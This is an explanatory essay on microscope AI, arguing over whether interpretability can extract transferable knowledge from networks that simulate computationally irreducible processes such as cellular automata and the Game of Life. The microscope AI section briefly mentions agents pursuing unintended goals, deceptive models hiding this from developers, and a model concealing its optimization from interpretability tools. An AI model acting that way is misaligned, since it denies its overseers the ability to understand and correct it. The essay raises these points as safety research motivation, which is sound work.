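# What interpretability can extract from a model that simulates rather than abstracts

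## Reading knowledge out of a model, and the argument that there may be none

Interpretability is the study of what happens inside trained neural networks. Most of the work aims to check or control the networks themselves. A network that predicts some part of the world well may also have learned facts about it that nobody knows yet, and a smaller part of the work aims to extract them. Whether researchers can do so depends on both their tools and how the network makes its predictions.

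The Sun, the Earth and the Moon return to nearly the same arrangement about every 18 years and 11 days, a period astronomers call the saros, so an eclipse today means a similar eclipse one saros from now. A model that contains this number can forecast an eclipse ten periods ahead by multiplying the number by ten, without simulating the Moon's orbits in between. *The limited upside of interpretability* reproduces a passage in which the ecologist Brian Beckage and colleagues use astronomy as their standard case of this kind of prediction, because a model can give the Earth's position millions of years ahead without computing the positions in between. Someone who found the saros inside the eclipse model could then make the same forecasts by hand, without the model.

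Suppose a model forecasts a cellular automaton, which is a row of cells, each either 0 or 1, that all update together at each step under a fixed rule. To forecast the row a thousand steps ahead, the model computes every row in between. Someone who inspects the model finds the rule and a loop that applies it. To forecast from a new starting row, they also have to go through the thousand steps.

The automaton model simulates the process by computing each successive state, so the amount of computation grows with the number of steps. The eclipse model has a shortcut, a method that reaches a later state with much less computation than working through all the states before it. It also has an abstraction, a shorter description that leaves out detail (here, nearly everything about the Moon's path) but still supports useful predictions.

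### Microscope AI

Microscope AI is the proposal to train a model in order to look inside it. It comes from Chris Olah, who led an interpretability team at OpenAI when the safety researcher Evan Hubinger described the idea in *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*. Hubinger wrote that post after much discussion with Olah, but presents it as an interpretation of Olah's views. Olah's favourite example was Google Translate. People normally use it for its translations, but the microscope version would be an interface to all the knowledge of languages implicit in the system.

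Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, reduces the proposal to two stages. Developers first train a predictive model on data that they want to understand, and use interpretability tools along the way to verify that the model is not performing any optimization, meaning a search for whatever scores best on some objective. They then use the same tools to work out what the model learned about the data, and people make their decisions in the light of it. Nobody deploys the model to act in the world. (Olah's version left room for an automated process to act on the insights too.)

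The case for microscope AI's safety is that it does not use an agent. An agent, a system that chooses and carries out actions, may pursue goals its developers did not intend, and a deceptive one may hide this from them. One response is to let the system optimize and try to make sure it optimizes for the right thing. Microscope AI instead aims for a model that does no optimization, which Hubinger argues avoids many of the worst problems. Hubinger reports that Olah complained that the AI safety community had come to accept that somebody has to build agents, when no universal law compels anyone to.

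Hubinger did not think this settled the matter. A model of the world that can answer "what is the best action for this agent in this state?" presumably has to run some search, and it is unclear where modelling ends and optimizing begins. The tools would also have to catch optimization before the model could conceal it. Another question is whether understanding without agents is useful enough. Hubinger thought it might be for a few large decisions, such as those involved in running a company or directing research, but saw little use for it in fine motor control or in large numbers of small decisions. Olah agreed that microscopes were unlikely to be competitive and considered other uses of interpretability more important.

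All of these doubts assume that the model contains something worth finding. Hubinger asks how much work extraction will take. Olah expected models' concepts to get crisper as the models approached human level, and then to stay crisp but become alien. His worry is that people will not be able to follow those concepts. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), a review of the field, makes the assumption explicit by saying that if an AI outperforms human-designed tools in some science, this suggests that it represents something about the world that people do not know. The automaton model is an awkward case for this view because it would outperform any person who tried to guess the thousandth row just by taking a thousand small steps without error.

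Microscope AI depends on getting transferable insight from a model, meaning knowledge a person can take out of the model and apply to new cases without running it. Rebuilding the same computation on another machine has to count as running the model, since otherwise a copy of the file would be an insight. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) gives an example of an explanation that is correct but not transferable, which is the full trace of a network's computation on one input, with every number in order. Such a trace can be written for any network and any input, and it is even a formal proof that this input leads to this output. But it is neither short nor illuminating, and each new input requires another trace.

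### What there is to look at

A neural network is a long calculation on lists of numbers, arranged in layers. Each layer multiplies the entries of the list it receives by stored numbers, adds up the results, applies a simple non-linear function and passes the new list to the next layer. Training adjusts the stored numbers, called weights, which then stay fixed. The lists that pass between layers are called activations, and they differ from input to input.

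Anything general that a network has learned must be in its weights, because nothing else carries over from one input to the next. Its activations contain what it computes about a particular input. If the network simulates a process, we would expect its weights to contain the update rule (the fixed rule that turns one state of the process into the next) and its activations to contain the trajectory, which is the sequence of states from one starting point.

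A probe is a small model that researchers train to read a chosen quantity from a network's activations. If a network forecasts an automaton ten steps ahead, a researcher might train a probe on a middle layer to recover the row after five steps. Success would show that the information is present, but not that the network uses it, because probes detect correlations and not causes, as Sharkey and colleagues stress. A probe also finds only what its builder thought to look for, since it needs a concept that somebody has already defined well enough to label data with. This is a serious limitation for microscope AI.

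Activation patching tests which parts of a network's internal activity affect its output. The researcher runs the network on one input, replaces part of its activity with activity from a run on another input, and checks whether the output changes. In Sharkey and colleagues' example, the network completes "the capital of France is" with activations patched in from the same sentence about Italy. If the answer changes from Paris to Rome, the patched part carries whatever distinguishes the two countries. The test doesn't detect what the two runs share, such as the fact that the answer is a city. With an automaton, one could patch in activity from a different starting row and see whether the forecast changes as the rule dictates.

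### Cellular automata

Automata are the usual test bed for these questions because the experimenter knows the rule exactly. The simplest family is the elementary cellular automata. Each cell's next value depends on its own value and those of its two neighbours. Three binary cells can form eight patterns, and a rule has to assign a 0 or a 1 to each of them, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible rules. The physicist and software entrepreneur Stephen Wolfram numbered them by writing the eight patterns in a standard order, putting the rule's output under each, and reading the outputs as a binary number. For rule 30 this gives:

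| Left, own and right cell | 111 | 110 | 101 | 100 | 011 | 010 | 001 | 000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next value of the cell | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The bottom row, 00011110, is 30 in binary. Starting from a single 1 in a row of 0s, the rule produces 111, then 11001, then 1101111, and the pattern keeps spreading without settling into any obvious order.

Wolfram also sorted automata into four classes by their behaviour. Under class I rules, nearly every starting row ends in a uniform state. Class II rules settle into stable or repeating patterns, while class III rules produce what looks like noise. Class IV rules mix order and disorder, forming small structures that travel along the row and collide. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026), a paper on how much an observer with limited computing power can learn from data, uses rules 15, 30 and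 54 as examples of classes II, III and IV. Rule 110 is another well-known class IV rule. Matthew Cook proved in 2004 that it is Turing-complete (recounted in *On the Spatiotemporal Dynamics of Generalization in Neural Networks*, 2026), which means it can carry out any computation given a suitable starting row.

The classes are less precise than the numbering. *ConwayNet* (2026) notes that researchers have assigned rules to them largely by looking at the patterns. Membership in class III is therefore a reason to suspect that a rule has no shortcut, but it is far from proof.

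John Conway's Game of Life runs on a two-dimensional grid where each cell has eight neighbours. A dead cell with exactly three live neighbours comes alive, a live cell with two or three live neighbours survives, and every other cell is dead at the next step. The glider is a pattern of five live cells that reappears every four steps, shifted one cell diagonally. Anyone who knows this can predict that a lone glider will be 100 cells further along the diagonal after 400 steps, without computing the grids in between. This rule is an abstraction within a system whose behaviour is, in general, very hard to predict, and it works only while nothing gets in the glider's way.

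### The argument in four steps

The pessimistic argument about microscope AI goes as follows.

1. The domain is computationally irreducible: no method computes its later states with substantially less work than running it.
2. An accurate predictor of the domain must therefore do the steps.
3. Its weights need hold only the update rule and the machinery to repeat it.
4. So there is no transferable insight in the model for anyone to read out.

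The first step of the argument comes from Wolfram's *Can AI Solve Science?*, which treats both a system and whoever tries to predict it as carrying out computations, and holds that neither computation is in general more sophisticated than the other. A predictor, human or artificial, therefore cannot count on finding the outcome without working through the steps. Applying this broad principle to a given system takes further work. *Explaining Emergence* (2023) points out that even the informal version, that no formula gives step n directly, means little until one says which operations a formula may use. *Unpredictability and Computational Irreducibility* (Zwirn and Delahaye, 2011) proposes a formal definition. Wolfram adds a large qualification, that every irreducible system contains infinitely many "pockets" of reducibility, which are aspects, such as the glider, that one can say something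 about with limited effort.

Step 2 depends on the word "accurate". A network without enough computation to do the steps can approximate or fail, and Finzi and colleagues saw both. They trained language models to predict the outcome of 48 steps of an automaton on 64 cells. Under rule 30 the models made no progress. Under rule 54 they improved slowly as they got more computation. Another experiment with rule 54 compared a model that predicted the final row directly with one that could write out the intermediate rows. Up to a certain amount of computation the direct model did better, they believe by learning about travelling structures and their collisions. Beyond that point the step-by-step model abruptly did better, likely because it had learned the rule itself and had enough computation to apply it repeatedly. So step 2 seems right for exact prediction with computation to spare. How far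 it applies to real models depends on how often they are in that position, and for natural data Finzi and colleagues think brute-force simulation is probably out of reach of any physical observer.

The third step is a claim about what the weights *need* to hold, which may differ from what they do hold. Sometimes the two coincide. In *Differentiable Logic Cellular Automata* (2025), a model made of logic gates learned the rule of the Game of Life perfectly. It actively used 336 of its 3,199 available gates, and the resulting circuit ran correctly on a larger grid than the one in training. But training may not find a rule even when the rule is short. Springer and Kenyon found in 2021 that ordinary convolutional networks could not reliably learn even a single step of Life unless they were much wider than the rule requires, a result that *It's Much Easier for Neural Networks to learn Game of Life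 Dynamics* (2026) takes as its starting point. And in the experiments of *Slower Generalization, Faster Memorization* (2026), models rarely generalized on rule 150, which only checks whether the number of 1s among three cells is odd. Networks like these may end up with far more in their weights than the rule, and we have to inspect the weights to find out whether the surplus is insight or clutter.

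Step 4, the last, is the weakest as it stands, partly because the update rule may itself be new knowledge. With automata, the experimenter chose the rule, so finding it in the weights adds nothing. In a natural domain, nobody may know the rule, and reading it out of a network would be the kind of discovery physicists spend careers on. Knowing the rule would not remove the work of forecasting, but it has other uses. For instance, the definition of an elementary automaton is enough to show, without simulation, that changing a single cell cannot affect anything more than n cells away after n steps, whatever the starting row. A safer version of step 4 is that the model holds no insight *beyond the rule and what follows easily from it*.

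The other difficulty is that the model may not represent coarser facts about its domain, which may be quite predictable even where exact prediction is irreducible. The temperature and pressure of a gas, for example, are predictable when the path of each molecule is not. But a network that simulates every molecule has no need to represent temperature anywhere, so a good coarse description of the domain can exist without being in the weights. Researchers could run the simulator many times and look for regularities in its outputs. That may well be worth doing, but it uses the model to run experiments and doesn't involve examining its internals.

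### Two claims about irreducibility

The argument above is about irreducibility in the domain, meaning the thing the model predicts. Writers on interpretability sometimes confuse it with a different argument, about irreducibility in the network's own computation.

Three arguments are about the network. *The limited upside of interpretability* argues that an advanced AI and its environment plausibly form an irreducible system, so that running the AI is in general the most efficient way to predict its behaviour, and it expects little from studying the AI's circuits. In *What's Really Going On in Machine Learning?*, Wolfram suggests that training typically lands on some wild computation that happens to work, with no mechanism that anyone could identify and explain. *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones* (2026) cites the "Complexity Gap Theorem", according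 to which any explanation significantly simpler than a model must fail on some inputs. A commenter on the first essay made what seems the right reply to its stronger conclusions, which is that nobody can predict AlphaZero's chess moves without running it, but someone who roughly understands how it works inside can predict that it will win.

Neither claim implies the other. The Game of Life is a very strong candidate for an irreducible domain, yet the network that learned it is a circuit of 336 gates that a patient person could check by hand. Conversely, adding numbers and keeping the remainder, as on a clock face, is easy for people, but a small transformer learned to do it with a method built from Fourier transforms. Sharkey and colleagues report that researchers understood this method only in retrospect.

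The two claims also have different consequences. If networks' own computations were beyond explanation, all interpretability work would be affected, including safety audits and the attempt to find the saros inside an eclipse forecaster, and the natural response would be to improve the tools. Better tools would not make an irreducible domain reducible. Olah pictured interpretability at its best as reverse compilation, which turns a network into code that people can read, perhaps as much code as the whole Linux kernel. For a network that simulates an irreducible automaton, the code might be only a dozen lines, but a person who had read it would still have to run it to find the thousandth row.

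## Processes that cannot be predicted faster than they run

The pessimistic argument starts from the claim that some domains are computationally irreducible, meaning that no method can predict them with far less computation than their own evolution takes. Wolfram proposed the idea in the early 1980s and developed it in *A New Kind of Science* (2002). *Announcing the Rule 30 Prizes* (Wolfram, 2019) contrasts it with a common assumption in the mathematical sciences, that anyone with the right model and enough cleverness will find such a method. A formula gives the future positions of two bodies orbiting each other under gravity, but nobody has found a comparable formula for three bodies in general. Wolfram suspects that none exists, and that many systems are like this.

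The suspicion comes from Wolfram's principle that neither a system nor its predictor is in general the more sophisticated computer. In *Setting the Demons Loose*, Tabatabaei Ghomi (2022) spells out the principle's central conjecture, that any process that does not settle into a constant or repeating pattern is universal (Turing-complete). Nobody has proved this conjecture. Tabatabaei Ghomi also complains that Wolfram never makes clear what "as many steps of computation" means, so we begin with a case where we can count the steps.

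### Rule 90 and rule 30

Under rule 90, each cell becomes the exclusive-or (⊕) of its two neighbours, which is 1 if they differ and 0 if they are the same. If five cells in a row start with values a, b, c, d and e, then after one step the second cell holds a⊕c and the fourth holds c⊕e. After two steps the middle cell holds (a⊕c)⊕(c⊕e), which equals a⊕e because the two c's cancel. So two steps combine the cells two places away in the same way that one step combines the immediate neighbours.

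The same cancellation works again with the longer stride, so four steps combine the cells four places away, and eight steps combine the cells eight places away. After ten doublings the stride is 1,024, so a cell's value after 1,024 steps is the exclusive-or of the two starting cells 1,024 places to its left and right, which takes a single operation to compute.

Other numbers of steps take more computation. Since 1,000 = 512 + 256 + 128 + 64 + 32 + 8, predicting 1,000 steps takes six jumps, one for each term. Each jump doubles the number of starting cells involved, so the answer is the exclusive-or of 2⁶ = 64 cells. The worst case below 1,024 is 1,023 steps, which involves 1,024 starting cells and 1,023 operations.

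The direct method takes far more computation. A cell after t steps depends on three cells in the row before, five in the row before that, and so on back to 2t − 1 cells in the first row after the start. Computing the cell therefore takes 1 + 3 + 5 + … + (2t − 1) = t² updates, or 1,048,576 for t = 1,024.

Nobody knows a shortcut for rule 30 like the one for rule 90. If p, q and r are the values of the left neighbour, the cell itself and the right neighbour, the cell's next value is the remainder when p + q + r + qr is divided by 2. Without the product qr, this would be rule 150, which, like rule 90, has a complete algebraic theory. Those two rules use only exclusive-ors, and combining exclusive-ors gives more exclusive-ors, so terms keep cancelling. Because rule 30 also has the product, the formulas for two steps, three steps and so on grow as the rule is substituted into itself, and Wolfram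 sees no sign that they simplify in a way that would save work.

In 2019 Wolfram offered $30,000 in prizes for answers to three questions about the column of cells directly below a single starting 1 in Rule 30. He asked whether the column ever starts to repeat, whether 0s and 1s are equally common in the long run, and whether computing the nth cell takes at least on the order of n operations. The third question is about irreducibility, but a yes would still allow methods much faster than the direct one, which takes on the order of n² operations. Wolfram strongly suspects the answer is yes, but also expects somebody to find a method faster than n². All three questions were open in October 2026, according to Wolfram · Collatz · Mahler's *Rule 30*, a page on a website about the first question.

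Some parts of the rule 30 pattern are easy to predict. Every diagonal parallel to the right-hand edge repeats, with a period that is a power of 2. But the nth cell of the centre column lies on the nth diagonal, and the periods grow very long. The 54th diagonal repeats only after 4,194,304 rows. One kind of shortcut would be a machine with a fixed number of internal states that reads the binary digits of n, starting from the last, and then outputs the nth cell. *Diagonal Periods and Newton Supports of Rules 30, 86 and 135* (2026) shows that such a machine needs at least 8,191 states for rule 30's centre column. For the column next to the centre in rule 150, a handful is enough, because the machine only has to check whether n ends in an even or an odd number of zeros. This small result rules out only simple shortcuts of this kind and leaves the prize question open.

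### A more exact definition

Irreducibility originally meant that the only way to know state n is to go through all the states before it. Zwirn and Delahaye point out that this definition fails if taken literally. A program could swap every 0 and 1 in the starting row, compute the swapped version of each later row, and swap the last one back. It would never compute the true intermediate rows, but it would save no work.

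A method can skip the intermediate results and still save little computation. Until the 1990s, people assumed that finding the nth digit of π required finding all the earlier ones. In 1995 Simon Plouffe discovered how to compute a digit without them, but Wolfram notes that the method still needs at least on the order of n operations.

A better definition has to count work. Israeli and Goldenfeld (2006), in *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems*, require that one either run the automaton for t steps or do a computation of equivalent complexity. Zwirn and Delahaye compare how the cost of listing all the rows up to row n grows with the cost of producing row n directly, starting from a single 1:

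| Rules | Listing every row up to n | Producing row n directly |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 4 | order n | constant |
| 2, 6 | order n | order n |
| 90, 158 | order n² | order n |
| 30, 110 | order n² | unknown |

The operation counts are for computing a whole row, which can be 2n + 1 cells wide, so just writing it down may take on the order of n operations. Rules 2 and 6 draw a single sloping line, and Zwirn and Delahaye exclude them as too simple to be called irreducible. Only automata like those in the last line could be irreducible.

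Their final definition also restores a looser form of the idea of following the same path. It requires any program that produces state n to pass through data from which each earlier state could be recovered with little extra computation. The program that swaps 0s and 1s does this. They prove that if a process is irreducible in this sense, no program can compute its nth state faster than the best simulation can, where "faster" means that the running time grows more slowly with n.

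The definition has to refer to growth because small savings are always available. After two steps of an elementary cellular automaton, a cell's state depends on five of the starting cells, so a table with 32 entries is enough to advance two steps at a time. Computing one cell after 1,024 steps then takes 523,776 look-ups instead of 1,048,576 updates. Advancing more steps at a time saves more but needs much bigger tables. The definition also requires one program that works for every n, because for any single n the fastest program just prints a stored answer.

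Failure to find a shortcut is only modest evidence that there is none. The successive powers of 3, written in base 6 one below the other, form a complicated pattern of digits that a cellular automaton generates exactly. Someone who saw only the cells might try to reach row 1,024 by running the rule, not knowing that the rows are powers of 3 and that ten squarings would get there. *Computational Irreducibility and Computational Analogy*, Zwirn's 2013 follow-up, mentions earlier work suggesting that irreducibility depends on how one represents a problem.

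Some computations have no large shortcuts. By the time hierarchy theorem, computers with more time can compute strictly more functions. Zwirn and Delahaye use this to show that no one can speed up a universal machine by more than a factor of about (log n)² across all the programs it runs. It is harder to prove such a limit for a particular process, such as rule 30 started from a single 1, because the proof has to cover every possible algorithm, including those nobody has thought of. Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026) gives this as the reason P versus NP, the question of whether every problem with easily checked solutions is also easy to solve, remains open. Wolfram observes that almost all known explicit lower bounds are weak and come down to the time needed to read the input, which for the nth cell of a column of rule 30 is just the digits of n.

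### What is proved and what is assumed about rule 110

More is known about rule 110 than about rule 30, because rule 110's gliders make it programmable. *Self-replication and Computational Universality* (2025) describes the two parts of Cook's proof that rule 110 is universal. The first part shows that some cyclic tag system can simulate a universal Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a general-purpose computer. A cyclic tag system is a very simple computer that works on a string of 0s and 1s with a fixed list of words. At each step it deletes the first symbol of the string and, if that symbol was a 1, adds the current word to the end. It then moves to the next word, returning to the top of the list when it runs out. The second part shows that rule 110 can simulate such a tag system. The starting row has a central pattern with a repeating pattern on either side, and collisions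 between gliders carry out the computation.

So no algorithm can answer every question about rule 110's unlimited future. The automaton never halts, so the usual question of whether a program halts needs a substitute. *Probabilistic Finite Automaton Emptiness is undecidable* (2024) cites one from Cook, which asks whether a particular type of glider will ever appear from a given starting middle segment.

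Universality alone doesn't determine how much computation it takes to predict a fixed number of steps. As Wolfram stresses, it means only that suitable starting rows exist, however long the computation from them takes. Cook (2009), in *A Concrete View of Rule 110 Computation*, recalls that people originally assumed rule 110 needed exponential time to simulate a Turing machine. If no faster simulation had been possible, a million steps of rule 110 might have contained only about twenty steps of useful computation, and a large shortcut would have been quite conceivable. Turlough Neary and Damien Woods then showed that polynomial time is enough, so the number of automaton steps grows only as a fixed power of the number of Turing machine steps.

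*Communication Complexity and Intrinsic Universality in Cellular Automata* (2009) builds on the result that predicting rule 110 is P-complete. P is the class of problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time. Predicting rule 110 is in P because one can run the rule step by step. NC is the class of problems that a parallel computer with polynomially many processors can solve in time polynomial in the *logarithm* of the input size. A P-complete problem is one of the hardest in P, in the sense that an NC algorithm for it would give an NC algorithm for every problem in P.

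A parallel computer of reasonable size can predict t steps of rule 110 in time that grows no faster than a power of log t if and only if P equals NC. Most complexity theorists expect P and NC to differ, but nobody has proved it. The question still appears to be open in December 2026, after a year in which AI systems settled many old problems in the field. In October, OpenAI released manuscripts solving 372 open problems, and P versus NC was not among the results that *Open No More* (Fortnow, 2026) singled out.

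A long failure to find a parallel method doesn't prove that none exists, either. In bipartite matching, the task is to pair off everyone in two groups using only pairs from a list of acceptable ones. Fast parallel methods have existed since the 1980s, but they needed random bits. Aaronson (2026), in *Bipartite matching is in NC!*, reports that five researchers removed that need in June 2026. Nobody had shown matching to be P-complete, so the result doesn't change the status of rule 110.

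If a starting row for rule 90 contains only a few 1s, the work of finding a cell's value after t steps grows with the number of digits in t rather than with t. No method can do this for rule 110 on every starting row with a short description, even if P equals NC. Such a method, combined with Neary and Woods's simulation, would let an ordinary computer finish exponentially long computations in polynomial time, which the time hierarchy theorem forbids.

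The literature on AI sometimes claims more than this. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (2025) argues that because rule 110 is Turing-complete, computing a cell in row N requires simulating each step in sequence, "without shortcuts", but Turing-completeness doesn't imply that. P-completeness supports a weaker version of the claim, assuming P differs from NC, but even then no one has ruled out a method that cuts t sequential steps to the square root of t. The 32-entry table already halves the number of sequential steps. These details matter for neural networks because they can do many computations in parallel, but their limited number of layers restricts how many they can do in sequence.

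### Chaos and randomness

Irreducibility is different from chaos, though people often confuse the two. A system is chaotic if small errors in measuring its starting state grow quickly, so that long-range forecasts need impossibly precise measurements. Such forecasts can fail because the data is imprecise, even when the computation is trivial.

The map that takes a number x between 0 and 1 to 4x(1 − x) is a standard example of a chaotic process with an exact formula. If we write the starting value as sin²θ, then one step gives 4 sin²θ cos²θ, which equals sin²(2θ). Each step doubles the angle, so the value after n steps is sin²(2ⁿθ), and we can calculate it without running the earlier steps. But each step also doubles any error in θ. An error of one ten-billionth of a radian grows to about 0.86 radians after 33 steps, which is too large for the forecast to be useful.

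Conversely, a digital computer corrects small voltage errors at every step, so they do not build up, yet it can run a program whose result nobody can get any faster. Cellular automata make it possible to separate error growth from the lack of a shortcut, because the experimenter knows the starting row exactly. Under rule 90, changing one starting cell changes exactly two cells after 1,024 steps, one on each side at a distance of 1,024. The disturbance travels at the maximum possible speed, but the shortcut for computing later rows still works.

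The difference between chaos and irreducibility matters for microscope AI. Chaos limits every forecaster, even one that simulates the system faithfully, while irreducibility limits only forecasters that try to avoid the simulation. If a network's forecasts of a chaotic system become inaccurate after a while, the errors don't indicate whether the network simulates the system or uses a shortcut.

Irreducibility is also distinct from randomness. The centre column of rule 30 looks random by every test Wolfram has tried, and 500,025,038 of its first billion cells are 1s. But a string is random in the mathematical sense that Zwirn and Delahaye use only if no program much shorter than the string can produce it, and a program of a few lines produces those billion cells. Zwirn and Delahaye contrast randomness with logical depth, introduced by Charles Bennett, which is roughly the time that the shortest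 program for a string takes to run. A truly random string is shallow, since its shortest program just prints it. The typical product of an irreducible process would have a short program that takes a long time to run. Zwirn and Delahaye considered defining irreducibility by depth, but rejected this because a process whose successive states are single bits could never qualify. However hard each bit was to find, a program could print it quickly once it was known.

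A random appearance also does not show that there is no shortcut. *Symmetric Nonlinear Cellular Automata as Algebraic References for Rule 30* (2026) proves that if fair coin flips set the starting row, every later cell of rule 30 is 1 with probability exactly one half. The proof uses only the fact that each new cell is the exclusive-or of the left neighbour and a function of the cell itself and its right neighbour. Rule 90 has the same form, so the same result holds for it, but the cancellation trick predicts its cells exactly. Tabatabaei Ghomi reports Wolfram's claim that no predicting models exist for class III, the class of automata that look like noise, yet uses rule 90 as the example of that class.

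### How strict a standard irreducibility sets

Tabatabaei Ghomi mainly argues against the theory in the philosophy of science that a phenomenon is emergent if it can be predicted only by simulation. Some philosophers had relied on irreducibility to guarantee that simulation is the only way to predict such phenomena. Tabatabaei Ghomi reviews the available definitions of irreducibility and argues that it rules out only predictions that cover all cases at once, extend over unlimited time, or are perfectly precise.

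Some definitions of these processes are based on undecidability, which means that no single algorithm answers a question such as "will this glider ever appear?" for every starting row. Several algorithms might still answer it for broad ranges of starting rows, and undecidability would not limit a scientist who needs only one of those ranges.

Definitions of irreducibility like Zwirn and Delahaye's compare how fast programs' running times grow. A process could therefore be irreducible by such a definition even if some other program finishes sooner over any period we care about. Tabatabaei Ghomi gives the example of a population of bacteria that doubles every generation. One program adds the new bacteria one at a time and needs 2ⁿ − 1 additions for n generations. Another doubles the total n times, and a third computes 2ⁿ by repeated squaring in about log n operations. The third is much faster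 for large n, but growth rates do not determine which program is fastest for small n. A wasteful version of the doubling program is slower than the one-at-a-time program until about the tenth generation.

This is correct, but it doesn't help microscope AI much. A person can't learn anything new to apply without running the program if it is faster only by a constant factor and still goes through the steps, like the one with the 32-entry table.

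The objection about precision matters much more. Scientists judge predictions by how accurate they are, and Tabatabaei Ghomi illustrates this with the Brier score, which meteorologists use. For each forecast, the score sums the squared differences between the probability given to each outcome and what happened (1 or 0), and these sums are then averaged over all forecasts. With two outcomes, scores range from 0 (perfect) to 2 (worst). A forecaster who is right on 60% of days and always 60% confident scores 0.48. One who is right equally often but always 90% confident scores 0.66. No real forecaster scores 0, but we still consider weather predictable. Likewise, hard optimisation problems often have fast approximate solutions, and coarse-graining, which replaces detailed states with summaries, can make some irreducible automata predictable.

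This does not refute step 1 of the four-step argument about microscope AI, but it weakens step 2, which is about accurate predictors. Most scientific models are meant to be useful, not exactly right for every starting state and any number of steps. A network that predicts well but not perfectly may rely on approximations that a person could learn from.

Tabatabaei Ghomi doesn't show that good approximations exist in any particular case, though, and sometimes there may be none. Giving every cell in the centre column of rule 30 a 50% chance of being 1 yields a Brier score of 0.5, and nobody has found a method that reliably does better with less computation than running the rule. Rule 54 is more promising, since the language models of Finzi and colleagues predicted it better than chance without writing out the intermediate rows.

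## How a neural network runs a simulation inside itself

To simulate a process, a network has to encode the current state in its activations, apply the update rule, and have a way to repeat it. Someone who looks inside could learn something different from each part. The Game of Life is a good first example because researchers have written networks for it by hand, so the purpose of every parameter is known.

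### Life in 23 numbers

A convolutional network does the same small calculation at every position on a grid. For Life, the calculation begins with 3×3 filters, each of which multiplies a cell and its eight neighbours by nine weights, adds up the results, and then adds a constant called a bias. The network usually then applies ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with 0 and leaves all others unchanged.

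Bibin and Dereventsov (2024), in *Data-Centric Approach to Constrained Machine Learning*, put Conway's rule in a form that suits such filters. A cell is alive at the next step if the 3×3 patch around it (including the cell itself) has at least three live cells and the cell has at most three live neighbours. Two filters can check this. One adds up the eight neighbours and subtracts 3, so after ReLU it gives 0 unless the cell is overcrowded. The other takes 3 and subtracts the number of live cells in the patch, so it gives 0 unless the patch is too empty. A final step takes 1, subtracts both results and applies ReLU again:

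| Cell now | Live neighbours | Live cells in patch | Overcrowding filter | Emptiness filter | Next value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dead | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Dead | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Dead | 4 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Live | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Live | 2 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Live | 3 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Live | 4 | 5 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Each of the two filters has nine weights and a bias, and the final step has two weights and a bias, which makes 23 parameters. The network applies the same 23 parameters at every cell, so it works on a board of any size.

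Someone who read these weights would find two neighbour counts and two cut-offs, and could state the rule of Life in a sentence. Other networks that run Life equally well would be harder to learn from. *Cellular automata as convolutional neural networks* (Gilpin, 2020) shows that a convolutional network can implement any cellular automaton. One of its constructions has a template for each possible patch, which for Life means 512 templates, each with its own output. Readers of that network would have to notice on their own that only the counts matter. How much people can learn from a network that implements a rule therefore depends partly on which implementation training finds. Gilpin also trained large networks on thousands of random automata and found that simpler rule tables led to networks whose layers specialised, while more complex tables led to shallower representations. So activations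 can give some idea of how far a rule can be compressed before anyone knows what the rule is.

The hand-built network encodes the state trivially, with one number per cell. Trained networks often use far more. In a natural domain, the encoding could be the most valuable part to read. Suppose a network forecasts the chemistry of a lake step by step. It must track whatever determines the next step, and if researchers found that it tracks a quantity nobody had thought to measure, they could then measure it in the lake. That insight would be transferable even if the network only simulated. Automata can't yield this kind of discovery because the experimenter supplies the state.

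### Learning the rule from examples

A network that can represent the rule may still fail to learn it. In *It's Hard For Neural Networks to Learn the Game of Life*, Springer and Kenyon (2020) used nearly the same minimal design, with an extra output stage that brings it to 25 parameters. They trained 64 copies, each from different random starting weights, on a million random boards. Three copies (4.7%) learned the rule. Networks had to be three times as wide before more than half succeeded.

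Success also depended on small details of the starting weights. When Springer and Kenyon flipped the sign of one starting weight from a successful run, training failed about 20% of the time. They connect this to the lottery ticket hypothesis, the idea that large networks learn well because they are likely to contain a small subnetwork that happens to start with good weights.

Learning several steps at once was much harder. A network that maps a board to the board two steps later has to learn to compute the intermediate board without seeing it, because the training data shows only the first and last boards. No minimal network learned to do this. Even networks 24 times as wide as necessary did not reliably learn three, four or five steps. Bibin and Dereventsov had more success with minimal networks on a single step by using a smoother activation function than ReLU and training on one carefully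 designed board. But none of their minimal networks learned three steps.

Convolutional networks start with an advantage on Life because their filters process each cell together with its neighbours. A transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, instead treats its input as a sequence of symbols. Each layer passes information between positions (a process called attention), then does a further calculation at each one. Berkovich and Buehler (2024), in *LifeGPT*, trained a 12-layer transformer on 10,000 pairs of successive boards. Each board was a string of 1,024 symbols, so the model had to learn which cells of a 32×32 grid are adjacent, and that the grid's edges wrap around.

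After about 20 passes through the data, LifeGPT predicted at least 99.9% of cells correctly. An accuracy of 99.9% allows about one mistake on a board of 1,024 cells, though the model usually did better. When Berkovich and Buehler fed its predictions back in as new inputs, it went wrong on three of ten test patterns. In two of them, the error started in a single cell and then spread. They conclude that LifeGPT approximates the rule very well without exactly replicating it. The failures tended to occur on nearly empty boards with small clusters of live cells near the edges. Another version, trained only on boards that were about half full, fell below 80% accuracy on some sparser boards. A rule extracted from either version would be Conway's rule plus some exceptions that reflect the training data rather than Life.

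In 2026, *It's Much Easier for Neural Networks to learn Game of Life Dynamics* traced much of the earlier difficulty to the choice of ReLU. As the number of live neighbours rises, a cell's next value goes from 0 to 1 and back to 0. A single ReLU never decreases as its input increases, so a network has to combine several to produce this rise and fall, which a single parabola can produce. The paper replaced ReLU with second-degree polynomials whose coefficients the network learns. All 128 training runs of the minimal design, which had 34 trainable parameters, then succeeded. So did another 128 runs with 29 trainable parameters, in which the ordinary weights after the first layer were frozen. In a smaller comparison of ten functions with 16 runs each, squaring the input succeeded in 94% of runs with 25 parameters, and ReLU succeeded in none.

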